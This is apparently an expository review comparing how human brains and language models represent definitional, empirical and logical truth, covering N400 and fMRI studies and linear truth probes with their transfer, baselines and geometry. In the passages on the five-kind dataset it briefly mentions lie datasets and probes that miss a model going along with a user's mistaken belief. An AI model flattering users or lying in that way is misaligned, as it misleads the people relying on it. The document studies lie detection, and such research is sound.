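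The experiment doesn't directly compare empirical and definitional truth, because "Dutch trains are sour" is a different kind of error from a false definition such as "A triangle has four sides". The false definition only gets the number of sides wrong, while the sentence about trains gives a taste to something that nobody tastes. That sentence is closer to a description of an inconceivable event than to an ordinary false statement, and people's ratings of impossible and inconceivable events suggest that this difference matters too. A closer test of definitions would use sentences such as "A fortnight is three weeks".

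The N400 is also a poor measure of truth. In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification* (Fischler, Bloom and colleagues, 1983), people judged sentences such as "A sparrow is a vehicle" and "A sparrow is not a vehicle". As expected, false sentences without "not" produced a larger N400 than true ones. Among sentences with "not", however, the true ones produced the larger N400. For example, "tree" produces a larger N400 in the true sentence "A robin is not a tree" than "bird" does in the false sentence "A robin is not a bird". The brain's response appeared to depend on the mismatch between robins and trees, regardless of the word "not".

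Fischler and colleagues took this as support for a theory that people understand a negative sentence in two steps, first grasping the statement inside it, "A robin is a tree", and then denying it. The theory also fits the usual pattern in reaction times, since people judge negative sentences more slowly than affirmative ones, and true negative sentences most slowly.

Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008), in *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, thought the problem lay in the sentences. People normally say "not" to correct something that somebody might have believed, and nobody believes that robins are trees. So they wrote 320 sets of sentences and had 30 students rate whether each sentence was true and whether anyone would naturally say it. They kept the 120 sets in which the true negative sentence sounded most natural and the 120 in which it sounded least natural. Another group of students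 then read the sentences, without having to judge whether they were true, while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The analysis used data from 24 of these students. This table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, for all sentences of each type.

| Type of negative sentence | Example | Rated truth | Rated naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, natural | With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous. | 4.52 | 3.90 |
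| False, from the natural sets | With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very safe. | 1.39 | 1.36 |
| True, unnatural | Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous. | 4.77 | 1.93 |
| False, from the unnatural sets | Bulletproof vests aren't very safe. | 1.25 | 1.26 |

In the natural sets, words that made a sentence false produced a larger N400 than words that made it true, and the effect was the same size with or without "not". In the unnatural sets, "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" produced about as large a response as its false counterpart, even though the students had rated it as clearly true. Readers can evidently take "not" into account straight away, but a true sentence that is pointless to say can produce as large an N400 as a false one.

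Nieuwland and Kuperberg did not claim that people never process negation in two steps. In the older experiments, "robin" was much more closely associated with "bird" than with "tree", and that association may have overwhelmed everything else. The dispute has continued. The University of Delaware's *Informative Use of Negation* describes an experiment in which people guessed the meanings of invented words. Learning that a guess was wrong helped them, so "not" was as informative as it could be, but the N400 was still unaffected by it.

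Whichever side is right, a signal in a language model that tracks how well words go together can be mistaken for a signal of truth unless the test sentences include some with "not". Marks and Tegmark include negated statements for this reason.

### Scanning people as they believe

The closest human counterpart to the experiments on models is a brain-imaging study, *Functional Neuroimaging of Belief, Disbelief, and Uncertainty* (Harris, Sheth and Cohen, 2007). Fourteen adults read short statements in a scanner and pressed a button to mark each one as true, false or undecidable. The scanner used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany activity in different parts of the brain. The statements were mathematical, geographical, autobiographical, religious, ethical, semantic (about the meanings of words) or factual. Scientific American's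 *Adam's Maxim and Spinoza's Conjecture* gives "(2 + 6) + 8 = 16" as one of the mathematical statements.

Each person had three scans of about a hundred statements each. Harris and colleagues pooled the answers from all seven subjects and compared the "true" ones with the "false" ones, much as a researcher might train a single probe on every kind of statement. One region, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, showed a stronger signal for "true". It lies low behind the forehead and helps connect knowledge with emotion and reward. Several other regions showed a stronger signal for "false", including the anterior insula, which also responds to tastes and pain.

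Pooling answers across topics helps reveal what the topics have in common, but it hides what is specific to each. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their method could not detect differences between types of belief. They did look at some topics separately, and the difference in brain activity between belief and disbelief looked similar for mathematical and ethical statements. This is interesting because mathematics and ethics have little else in common. But a classifier trained on one topic that also worked on the other would be stronger evidence than two similar brain maps.

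The shared signal may just reflect that the true statements were easier to judge, since people took 3.26 seconds on average to answer "true" and 3.70 to answer "false". Activity in the ventromedial region often falls when people concentrate on a task, and the difference arose because it fell further for "false" answers than for "true" ones. Harris and colleagues reply that effort alone is unlikely to explain the results, because "undecidable" answers took about as long as "false" ones (3.66 seconds) but produced a different pattern of activity. That argument is reasonable for "false" and "undecidable" answers, but less convincing for "true" and "false" ones, because their response times differed.

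Certainty is another possible explanation, because people who press "true" are usually also sure of their answer. Howlett and Paulus (2015), in *The Neural Basis of Testable and Non-Testable Beliefs*, therefore asked another 14 adults to judge whether each statement was true and to rate how certain they were. They also divided the statements into those that evidence could test and those that it couldn't, because people may reach the two kinds of belief by fundamentally different inferences. The effect of testability is hard to isolate, though, since untestable beliefs tend to be about ethics or religion, which are also more abstract and more emotional.

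*The Neural Correlates of Religious and Nonreligious Belief*, a follow-up from the same laboratory as the 2007 study, tested the shared signal on religious and ordinary statements in fifteen committed Christians and fifteen nonbelievers. In both groups, and for both kinds of statement, the ventromedial region again showed more activity for "true" than for "false". But according to UCLA Health's *Where religious belief and disbelief meet*, religious statements drew more on regions that govern emotion and people's sense of themselves, while ordinary statements drew more on networks for retrieving memories. The 2025 study *Self-referential belief shares common neural correlates with general belief* extends the idea of a common signal to what people believe about themselves.

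If these results hold up, people use different processes to judge different kinds of statement, then register the verdict in a similar way. A model could likewise use separate computations for each kind and represent the results along a single truth direction.

### Arguments from words and arguments from logic

The brain appears to handle inferences that depend on the meaning of a verb quite separately from those that depend on words like "if" and "or", although Frege's view implies that definitional truths belong with logical ones. Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009), in *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*, scanned people's brains while giving them arguments of both sorts. One of the logical arguments goes from "If both X and Z then not Y" to "If Y then either not X or not Z". One of the linguistic ones goes from "It was X that Y saw Z take" to "Z was seen by Y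 taking X". Both are valid, but checking the second requires keeping track of who took what and who saw it.

The same fifteen people also judged whether the sentences were grammatical. Monti and colleagues subtracted the activity during this task from the activity during reasoning, so that what remained would reflect inference rather than reading. People judged 90 per cent of the linguistic arguments correctly and 75 per cent of the logical ones, and the analysis left out the errors. Linguistic arguments activated areas on the left side of the brain that researchers have long associated with language. Logical arguments instead activated two areas further forward in the frontal lobes that had appeared in earlier studies of deduction. Both kinds of argument also activated a set of frontal and parietal areas that probably serve working memory and other general purposes.

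The linguistic arguments are only a rough stand-in for definitional truths, because they depend on rearranging the grammar of a sentence and none requires knowing that a bachelor is an unmarried man. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, that tasks like the linguistic one activate brain areas that respond to mental effort in general. That makes it harder to tell what the difference between the two kinds of argument reflects.

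Kean and colleagues therefore started by locating each person's language network, the areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. They then compared an easy and a hard form of deduction. In the easy form, people are told that a block isn't yellow if it is large, and then that it is large, so they can conclude directly that it isn't yellow. In the hard form, they are told instead that the block is yellow, and have to work backwards to conclude that it isn't large. The two forms use almost the same words, so any extra brain activity in the hard form should come from the reasoning.

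The language network responded to both forms of argument, since people had to read them, but it responded no more to the hard form than to the easy one. The difference was −0.04, compared with 1.55 between sentences and made-up words. The result was the same when the arguments were about nonsense, such as a "tep" that is "ag". Several frontal and parietal areas did respond more to the hard form. These areas lay outside the network that becomes active in most demanding tasks, so the extra activity was probably not just a sign of effort.

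Kean and colleagues also tested two adults whose language areas had suffered extensive damage. Neither could reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin". Yet one worked out the hidden rule in 39 of 40 number puzzles and the other in 19 of 25, about as well as healthy people do. On a test of visual patterns, they solved 26 and 25 of 30 problems, well above the average for their ages. This is impressive evidence that people can reason without language, but the patients weren't tested on the arguments about blocks, which they could not have read. Two patients is also a very small sample, though people with such severe damage to language are rare. And because both were adults, the results don't show whether children need language to learn to reason.

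In their review *Logic, language and the brain*, Monti and Osherson proposed that language matters only at the start of a deduction, when people turn the words they read into another form. If they are right, people would process logical and factual truths the same way at first, as sentences, and differently afterwards.

### When people mix up the kinds

People can fail to recognise a logical truth even though the brain has separate areas for logic. Daniel Osherson and Ellen Markman showed this with young children in 1975. They hid a coloured chip in one hand and said that the chip was either yellow or not yellow. Anyone who understands that sentence can tell it is true without seeing the chip. But many of the children thought they had to look at the chip first, treating a truth of logic as a question about the world. They made the same mistake with contradictions, such as the claim that the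 chip was both white and not white.

The children may have had the concept of a logical truth. Adults rarely say that something is either yellow or not yellow, so a child may reasonably assume that the speaker meant something more useful. Judging by the N400, the students in Nieuwland and Kuperberg's study seemed to have similar trouble with true sentences that were pointless to say.

Adults make a related mistake when they judge arguments. In 1983 Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard asked students whether conclusions followed from their premises, and varied whether the conclusions were believable. Here is a valid argument with a conclusion that is hard to believe: no nutritional things are inexpensive; some vitamin tablets are inexpensive; therefore some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. An invalid argument with a believable conclusion runs: no addictive things are inexpensive;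 some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but the premises would also fit a world in which cigarettes were the only addictive things. These are the percentages of arguments that the students accepted:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89 | 56 |
| Invalid argument | 71 | 10 |

The students were more likely to accept an invalid argument with a believable conclusion than a valid one with an unbelievable conclusion. Psychologists call this belief bias, and researchers have since looked for it in language models. The students still accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones, whether or not they believed the conclusion. The difference was 18 percentage points for believable conclusions and 46 for unbelievable ones, which suggests that people examine an argument more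 closely when they doubt its conclusion.

Ordinary people are no clearer than philosophers about where definitions end and facts begin. In *Water is and is not H₂O* (2020), Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe tested cases like Kripke's imagined liquid, which only resembles water, and found that people tend to think the liquid is water in one sense but not in another. If so, "Water is H₂O" may have no single right label in a dataset, because "water" has two uses and the sentence is closer to a definition in one of them.

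### What carries over to models

The human evidence best fits the prediction that groups definitions with facts and sets logic apart. People notice an error of meaning and an error of fact at about the same moment, and they often judge category membership by similarity instead of by definition. Deduction, in contrast, appears to use areas of the brain that ordinary reading does not. This evidence gives little support to Frege's grouping, but its support for the alternative is indirect because none of the experiments tested sentences like "A fortnight is two weeks" separately.

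The samples are also small, with 14 people scanned by Harris and colleagues and 15 by Monti and colleagues, and small studies can easily miss real differences. Harris and colleagues note that they set strict thresholds to avoid false alarms, even though this meant overlooking weaker effects, and that their scanner picked up less signal from some frontal areas than from the rest of the brain.

An fMRI scan is also far coarser than a record of a model's activations. In the study of belief, the slices were four millimetres thick, and each measurement combined the activity of a very large number of neurons. Two kinds of truth could therefore produce the same bright spot on a scan while relying on different neurons within it. In a model, researchers can read each activation separately. They can also remove a direction from the activations and test whether the model's judgements get worse, which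 they cannot do with a healthy person's beliefs.

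## Does a truth probe trained on one kind work on the others?

Researchers disagreed for years about whether truth probes transfer even from one set of facts to another. Much of the dispute was about statements containing the word "not".

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements about several subjects, such as animals, inventions and chemical elements, and tested each probe on a subject missing from its training data. The probes did fairly well, which suggested that the model represented truth similarly across subjects. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt these probes for a larger model and tried them on sentences containing "not", such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Probes trained on other subjects correctly labelled 81 to 83 per cent of ordinary science statements, depending on the layer, but only 37 to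 41 per cent of science statements with "not", which is worse than guessing.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added the original science statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated science statements rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent. They concluded that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in slightly different sentences.

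A few months later, Marks and Tegmark got much better transfer with simpler statements. They trained probes on comparisons of numbers, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and tested them on translations, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'". The two kinds of sentence have almost nothing in common except that each is either true or false. In models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the probes still labelled more than 95 per cent of the translations correctly, whichever method the researchers used to fit them. Transfer was worse in a model with 7 billion parameters, so Marks and Tegmark suggested that models develop a more general representation of truth as they get larger.

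### Why "not" causes trouble

Marks and Tegmark also found that probes transferred better when the training data included both statements and their opposites. They proposed that a probe can pick up features that accompany truth in one set of sentences and falsehood in another. One such feature might be how closely two words are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, and they appear together in both the true sentence "Beijing is in China" and the false sentence "Beijing is not in China".

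In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues argued that truth takes up two dimensions in a model's activations instead of one. True statements lie ahead of false ones along one dimension, with or without the word "not", but the order reverses along the other when "not" appears. Ying and colleagues note that this accounts for the earlier failures on negated statements.

A small example with invented numbers shows how the second dimension can mislead a probe:

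| Statement | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | True | (1, 2) |
| Paris is in Japan. | False | (−1, −2) |
| Paris is not in Japan. | True | (1, −2) |
| Paris is not in France. | False | (−1, 2) |

If we fit a difference-of-means probe on the first two statements, its direction is (2, 4). The probe gives "Paris is not in Japan" a score of 2 × 1 + 4 × (−2) = −6 and "Paris is not in France" a score of 6, so it ranks the false statement above the true one. If we fit the probe on all four statements, the second number averages zero for the true statements and for the false ones. The direction becomes (2, 0), and the probe ranks every true statement above every false one.

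This would explain why Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than chance. It may also explain why adding 550 negated statements helped so little, since the training data also included about 16,000 of the original statements, few of which contained "not". In the example, a training set with 3 per cent negated statements still gives a direction of about (2, 3.8), which ranks false negated statements above true ones. The comparison is rough because their probes were small neural networks, which could combine the numbers in more complicated ways.

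Probes also generalise better when trained on more varied data. Ying and colleagues report that, in Liu and colleagues (2024), probes trained on a single dataset were about 25 per cent less accurate on other datasets, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets worked well on new tasks.

### Predicting a model's own mistakes

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached a far more negative conclusion in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*. They used seven sets of questions, ranging from trivia and biology to arithmetic word problems. A probe trained on one set usually did much worse on the others, and the directions for different sets were often nearly at right angles to each other. Training a probe on six sets together did not make it work well on the seventh. The main exception was that probes did transfer among three sets that test recall of general facts.

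However, Azizian and colleagues trained their probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct, as marked by a second model. When a model makes a slip in a word problem, its activations need not represent the answer as false. A probe could still predict some mistakes from signs that a question is difficult, but arithmetic and trivia are probably difficult for different reasons. Marks and Tegmark instead used ready-made statements that their models could very probably judge correctly, and explicitly set aside the question of whether a model's own answers are correct.

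Azizian and colleagues' results are therefore strong evidence against a universal mistake detector, but only weak evidence that models represent the truth of different kinds of statement separately. Their probes trained on all seven sets at once did only slightly worse than probes trained on each set separately. This fits Ying and colleagues' argument that a shared direction can exist even when a probe trained on one set doesn't find it.

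### A dataset with five kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues tested whether truth probes transfer between kinds of truth, not just between topics. Their dataset includes fictional and ethical statements as well as definitional, empirical and logical ones. Fictional statements are true within a story, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Ethical statements are about whether an action, such as giving a jury the correct information, is wrong.

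Each kind except the ethical one has about 1,200 statements, half true and half false. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, wrote them in two steps. For the empirical statements, for instance, the researchers first asked it for 300 basic, widely known facts from a range of fields. They then asked it to make each fact false by adding "not", using an opposite, changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. "Peter Pan can fly" became "Peter Pan cannot fly", and Captain America's real name changed from Steve Rogers to Tony Stark. The researchers then removed poor or ambiguous statements by hand. They took the 4,000 ethical items from an older dataset called ETHICS, keeping only descriptions shorter than 100 characters.

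Ying and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They presented each statement as the assistant's reply to the request "Please tell me a fact." For the ethical items, the user described an action and the assistant replied "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". They fitted the probes by logistic regression, splitting the data into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four.

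Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 when tested on the kind of statement it was trained on. The probes also transferred well among the five kinds. For example, the probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. A version of Llama with 8 billion parameters showed a similar pattern.

A single probe trained on all five kinds, along with several sets of lies, did about as well on each as the best probe trained on one set alone. But probes trained on just one of the five kinds almost entirely failed to detect answers in which the model went along with a user's mistaken belief, so whatever the five kinds share is not a general sign of dishonesty.

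To get their best transfer scores, Ying and colleagues tried several layers, three ways of fitting a probe and three ways of choosing tokens. They kept the combination with the highest average transfer among the kinds, which used layer 33. This is a reasonable way to find out whether probes transfer well at even one layer. But the scores are for the most favourable layer they tried rather than a typical one, and they are probably slightly higher than they would be on new statements.

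### What transfer says about the three predictions

Frege's view implies that a probe trained on definitions should do better on logic than on facts. But the probe scored 0.99 out of a possible 1.0 on facts, so it could hardly do better on logic. This score fits better with the prediction that models store definitions and facts in the same way.

But that prediction also puts logical truths in a separate group, whereas the probes transferred well between logical statements and the other kinds. A probe can only detect the result of a judgement, so the model might still judge logical statements by a different process. The result also doesn't refute Frege, since some of the statements labelled definitional are not definitions by his test.

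Scores this close to the maximum are also weak evidence of which kinds are most alike. Suppose definitions and facts share one direction in the activations, while definitions and logic share ten. A probe needs only one good direction to rank the statements almost perfectly, so both pairs could score 0.99.

### Clues in the wording

A good transfer score shows that a probe detects something that accompanies truth in both kinds of statement, but not that it detects truth itself. This is a particular concern here because of how Gemini produced the false statements. It started from a true statement and often added "not", "never" or "cannot". It never negated a false statement to make a true one, such as by turning "Berlin is the capital of France" into "Berlin is not the capital of France". A probe could therefore do better than chance just by treating "not" as a sign of falsehood. This would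 work across definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements because the procedure was the same for all four.

We can work out how far this trick alone would go. Suppose that a share q of the false statements contain a negative word and that none of the true ones do. A classifier that looks only for negative words ranks those false statements below every true one. It cannot separate the remaining false statements from the true ones, so it gets half of those pairs right by chance:

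AUROC = q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

If a third of the false statements contained "not" or a similar word, the score would be 0.67. A score of 0.99 would require 98 per cent of them to contain such a word, which is implausible because Gemini had four ways of making a statement false. Negative words therefore can't explain the whole result. But the false statements may contain other clues, such as unusual numbers or awkward substitutions, and a probe could combine them.

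Ying and colleagues average the activations over every token, which may make such clues easier to pick up, because the token "not" then contributes directly to the average. They argue that their dataset is well controlled because true and false statements are mixed along the directions in which the activations vary most. This mixing rules out only very prominent differences between true and false statements. Truth itself has to lie along directions in which the activations vary less, and a clue in the wording could lie there too.

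Good transfer to the ethical items suggests that the probes do more than spot negative words. In these items, the user describes an action and the reply gives a verdict on it, such as "This is not wrong." As long as each verdict is right about equally often, a probe that relied on "not" would fail, because whether the reply is right can only be judged if the model has also taken in the action.

### Testing what wording alone can do

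The most direct check is a baseline classifier that uses only the wording. *How High Is 0.6?*, from October 2026, provides one for Marks and Tegmark's datasets. The classifier is trained on the same statements as the truth probe, with short runs of letters and words as its input.

Within a single dataset, wording predicts truth very well in some cases and hardly at all in others. The classifier is 46 per cent accurate on statements about which country a city is in, roughly what guessing would give, and 99 per cent accurate on "larger than" statements. A sentence that begins "Ninety-four is larger than" is nearly always true, so the classifier can learn which number words tend to come first in true sentences without comparing the two numbers. High accuracy from a truth probe trained and tested on such sentences therefore provides very little evidence that the probe detects truth.

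Transfer between datasets is more informative, because a clue that works in one dataset may be useless or misleading in another. The table gives accuracies (guessing would score 0.50) for the wording-only classifier and for difference-of-means probes in two of the models Marks and Tegmark tested.

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | Probe, 13 billion | Probe, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
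| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with and without "not" | Translations with "not" | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities without "not" | Cities with "not" | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, wording is no help at all, yet the probes are nearly always right. *How High Is 0.6?* expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over wording that the probe achieves:

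(probe − wording) / (1 − wording) = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 0.94

This is the best evidence so far that probes can find something closer to truth than a pattern of words, because the sentences about numbers and those about Spanish are so different that it is hard to think of a pattern of words that both share.

The results in the last two rows are much less encouraging. A classifier trained only on "larger than" sentences learns that a large number at the start is a sign of truth. It gets every "smaller than" sentence wrong, because there a large first number is a sign of falsehood. The probe in the smaller model does almost as badly. Marks and Tegmark had noticed that true and false statements separate in opposite directions for the two types of comparison in this model, but in the same direction in the larger one. Even in the larger model, the probe scores only 55 per cent, barely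 better than guessing.

A larger model does not always help. The probe trained on city statements without "not" correctly classified 75 per cent of the negated statements in the 13-billion-parameter model but only 37 per cent in the 70-billion-parameter one. The wording-only classifier also fell below chance on this test, probably because it had memorised pairs of cities and countries, which the negated statements reuse with the labels reversed.

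Both successful transfers in the table used training data that included opposites, and both failures used one-sided data. We would expect this from the Paris example, because opposites cancel out features such as association and the size of the first number, so the probe has to rely on whatever is left.

Nobody appears to have run a wording-only baseline on the five-kind dataset. Ying and colleagues don't report one, though they acknowledge that text written by a model may contain misleading clues, and *How High Is 0.6?* does not cover their data. The encouraging results for Marks and Tegmark's statements may not apply here, because those datasets use different templates, whereas Gemini used the same methods to make falsehoods of four of the five kinds. Researchers could check this with little effort by training a classifier on the words of the definitional statements, testing it on the empirical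 ones, and comparing its score with the probe's 0.99. Adding true statements containing "not" to each kind would also show whether the failures that Levinstein and Herrmann found still occur.

### Likely, accepted or true?

Probes might also respond to how likely a sentence is. Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability their largest model gave it. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation was 0.95 for translations but −0.89 for translations with "not", where true statements tended to be less likely than false ones. They then trained probes on text that made no factual claims but ended in a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did well on some datasets, including the ordinary translations, but worse than chance on others, such as ones where truth and likelihood don't match. Likelihood alone therefore can't explain why some probes work on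 translations both with and without "not".

The five-kind dataset has no such safeguard. Gemini made most of the false statements by altering well-known true ones, which usually makes a sentence less likely. Truth and likelihood are therefore probably correlated in the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, and a probe that detected only likelihood might transfer well among them. Here too, one could check by ranking the statements by the probability the model gives them and comparing that ranking's AUROC with the probe's.

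It is harder to separate truth from what people generally accept. Marks and Tegmark say they cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable" because their statements are simple and uncontroversial. A dataset of basic, widely known facts has the same limitation. Researchers could test the difference with popular misconceptions, such as the idea that goldfish have a memory of three seconds. They would have to choose misconceptions that the model labels false when asked. Otherwise, the probe might score a misconception as true only because the model had learned it as fact.

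The results on fictional statements suggest that the probes detect something broader than literal truth. "Peter Pan can fly" is not literally true, because Peter Pan does not exist, but a probe trained on facts about the real world ranks statements like this above their false counterparts. Perhaps the model treats the sentence as short for "In the story, Peter Pan can fly", which is an ordinary truth about a book. Or the shared direction may reflect whether a sentence agrees with the usual account of its subject, whether that subject is a country, a shape or a fictional place. High transfer scores are consistent with both explanations.

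### Statements in context

A probe's score for a statement can also depend on the sentences before it. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Truth-value judgment in language models* using school science questions. One asks whether New York's shortest period of daylight occurs in December or June. Before the answer, the researchers could insert relevant statements, such as "New York is in the northern hemisphere."

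We often want the score to change. In one test on Llama-2-7b, a probe trained without any inserted statements gave answers an average probability of 0.50 when they stood alone, 0.78 when the inserted statements supported them, and 0.24 when the statements contradicted them. But on average, unrelated statements moved the score 0.90 times as far as relevant ones, and strings of random characters moved it 1.04 times as far. When Schouten and colleagues trained the probe on answers that followed relevant statements, these figures fell to 0.58 and 0.52, still well above the ideal of zero.

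All the statements in the five-kind dataset, except the ethical items, follow the same short request for a fact. Any effect of that request on the probe's scores is about the same for true and false statements, so it would hardly change their ranking. If a probe had to compare statements from different conversations, differences between the conversations might shift the scores enough to change the ranking. The statements are also mostly plain, textbook-style sentences, so a probe that transfers well among them may not transfer well to slang, misspellings or roundabout phrasing.

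### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe that sorts statements into true and false scores every sentence, including those about things the model cannot know. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) tested this with invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The paper counts a statement as neither true nor false for the model if what the model has learned supports neither the statement nor its negation strongly enough.

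The researchers combined sentences about invented things with true and false ones about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. They tested 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Several of the probes, including a difference-of-means probe, were trained only on sentences labelled "true" or "false". To be fair to these probes, the researchers let them withhold a verdict when the evidence did not clearly favour one label. Even so, the probes often labelled sentences about invented things as true or false with high confidence.

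Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad got better results by training three probes, one each for true statements, false statements and statements that are neither, and combining their scores. Their method also looks for the most informative tokens instead of reading only the last one. They conclude that models have a third signal, separate from those for truth and falsehood. But names such as "Staakess" and "greging" also look unusual, so the third probe could be detecting unfamiliar strings of letters. A wording-only baseline would help here too. The researchers say that more natural examples of missing knowledge are needed, such as events that happened after a model's training.

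Their study also tests transfer between definitions and facts, because one of its datasets consists of statements about words, such as "Corsage is a synonym of a nosegay". Probes trained only on true and false statements about one topic (words, cities or medicines) had limited success on the others. This seems to conflict with the score of 0.99 that Ying and colleagues report, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used smaller models and more obscure statements, included many true statements containing "not", and required the probes to recognise a third category.

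They also scored the labels the probes assigned, whereas AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks statements. Suppose a probe gives true definitions scores of 8 and 9, false definitions 6 and 7, true facts 3 and 4, and false facts 1 and 2. Within each kind, it ranks every true statement above every false one. But if we use the definitions to set the boundary between "true" and "false" at 7.5, the probe labels every factual statement false. The definitions and facts in this example share a truth direction, but we would still need a new boundary to label a single fact.

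## What do the kinds share inside the model, and what is separate?

A probe trained on definitions ranks facts almost perfectly, so the model's representations of the two kinds of truth must have something in common. They can still differ considerably, as a small example shows.

### Good transfer with separate parts

Suppose each activation consists of three numbers. True definitional statements centre on (1, 1, 0) and false ones on (−1, −1, 0). True empirical statements centre on (1, 0, 1) and false ones on (−1, 0, −1). Individual statements scatter around these points with a variance of 0.1 along each axis. The first number tracks both kinds of truth, the second only definitional truth, and the third only empirical truth.

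Ignoring length, difference of means gives the direction (1, 1, 0) for definitions and (1, 0, 1) for facts. The usual way to compare two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles:

cos = (w₁·w₂) / (|w₁| |w₂|) = 1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

The two probes are therefore 60 degrees apart, yet the definitional probe transfers to facts almost perfectly. It gives true facts an average score of 1 and false ones −1, with a variance of 0.2 within each group. The difference in score between a random true fact and a random false one averages 2, with a standard deviation of √0.4, or about 0.63. That average is 3.2 standard deviations above zero, which gives an AUROC of 0.999 if the scores are normally distributed.

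If we delete the first number from every activation, new probes still separate true from false within each kind almost perfectly, using the second number for definitions and the third for facts. But the definitional probe now gives true and false facts the same average score, so transfer falls to 0.5. Nobody could have predicted this from the transfer score of 0.999, so researchers have to remove what the kinds share to find out what is separate.

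### Why related probes can look unrelated

Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine between truth probes was close to zero for most pairs of datasets, even pairs with excellent transfer, such as definitional and empirical statements. Azizian and colleagues had treated similar near-zero cosines as a sign that truth has a different geometry in each task.

The ordinary cosine is misleading here because it gives all 8,192 numbers in an activation the same importance. The activations in this experiment vary mainly along fewer than 100 directions, and a probe's weights on the rest have almost no effect on its scores. For example, suppose we add a fourth number, the same for every statement, to the toy activations, and the definitional probe gives it a weight of 3. The cosine between the probes drops from 0.5 to 0.21, although both still rank the statements as before.

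Ying and colleagues therefore use a weighted version, the Mahalanobis cosine:

cos_Σ = (w₁·Σw₂) / √((w₁·Σw₁)(w₂·Σw₂))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test statements, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. For the empirical statements in the three-number example, its rows are (1.1, 0, 1), (0, 0.1, 0) and (1, 0, 1.1). The first entry is 1.1 because the difference between true and false contributes 1 and the scatter contributes 0.1. The weighted cosine between the two probes is then

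cos_Σ = 2.1 / √(1.2 × 4.2) ≈ 0.94

which fits the excellent transfer much better than 0.5 does. In the real data, the weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in transfer scores between pairs of datasets (R² = 0.98), compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine.

This result is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the same test statements. A value of 0.94 means that the definitional probe scores facts much as the empirical probe does. Since the empirical probe ranks facts almost perfectly, the definitional probe should rank them well too. Computing the weighted cosine requires a probe trained on the target kind, so it can't predict transfer to a kind of statement that nobody has labelled. It is mainly useful for correcting the assumption that probes at nearly right angles must detect different things.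 It doesn't show whether each kind also has a signal of its own, since it is 0.94 in the example even though each kind has one.

### Removing shared directions first

To look for such signals, Ying and colleagues devised a procedure that they call stratified INLP. INLP stands for iterative nullspace projection, an older method that alternates between training a probe and removing its direction. The new version works as follows:

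1. Train one probe on all ten sets of statements together (the five kinds of truth and five sets of lies).
2. Remove from every activation whatever lies along that probe's direction.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and repeat. Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones.
4. Do the same for smaller groups of sets that still share something.
5. Finally, train probes on one set at a time and check whether they work on the others.

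The first shared direction's classification accuracy ranged from 85 per cent on logical statements to 100 per cent on a set about insider trading, and the next few shared directions also did well on every set. After the researchers removed the shared directions, each set still had directions that classified its own statements accurately, but most of these were close to chance on the other sets.

The paper gives inconsistent counts of the directions removed before this last step. The main text lists five for all the sets, three for the fictional, logical, empirical and definitional statements, and six for the definitional, empirical and fictional ones, for a total of 14. A caption in the appendix adds three for a group of honesty tests and changes the last two numbers to four and ten, for a total of 22. Another chart's title gives the total as 21. The count matters because removing more of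 what the kinds share makes it more convincing that a remaining direction is specific to one kind.

The leftover directions also need careful interpretation, because they can mix the original signals. In the three-number example, a probe trained on both kinds together would point along (2, 1, 1), not along the shared first axis. Removing that direction moves true definitions to (0, 0.5, −0.5) and true facts to (0, −0.5, 0.5). A probe can still read truth within each kind, but a probe for one kind now ranks the other backwards. The remaining "definitional" direction mixes the definitional axis with the reversed empirical one, so it reflects a real difference between the kinds but isn't one of the signals we put into the example.

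Something similar happens with data unrelated to truth. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how image models represent photographs of faces. In all four models, they erased one attribute of the faces across all the photographs but could still detect it within groups that shared a second attribute. Leftover signals like this are therefore common when people pool different groups of data, and they don't by themselves show that the groups are natural.

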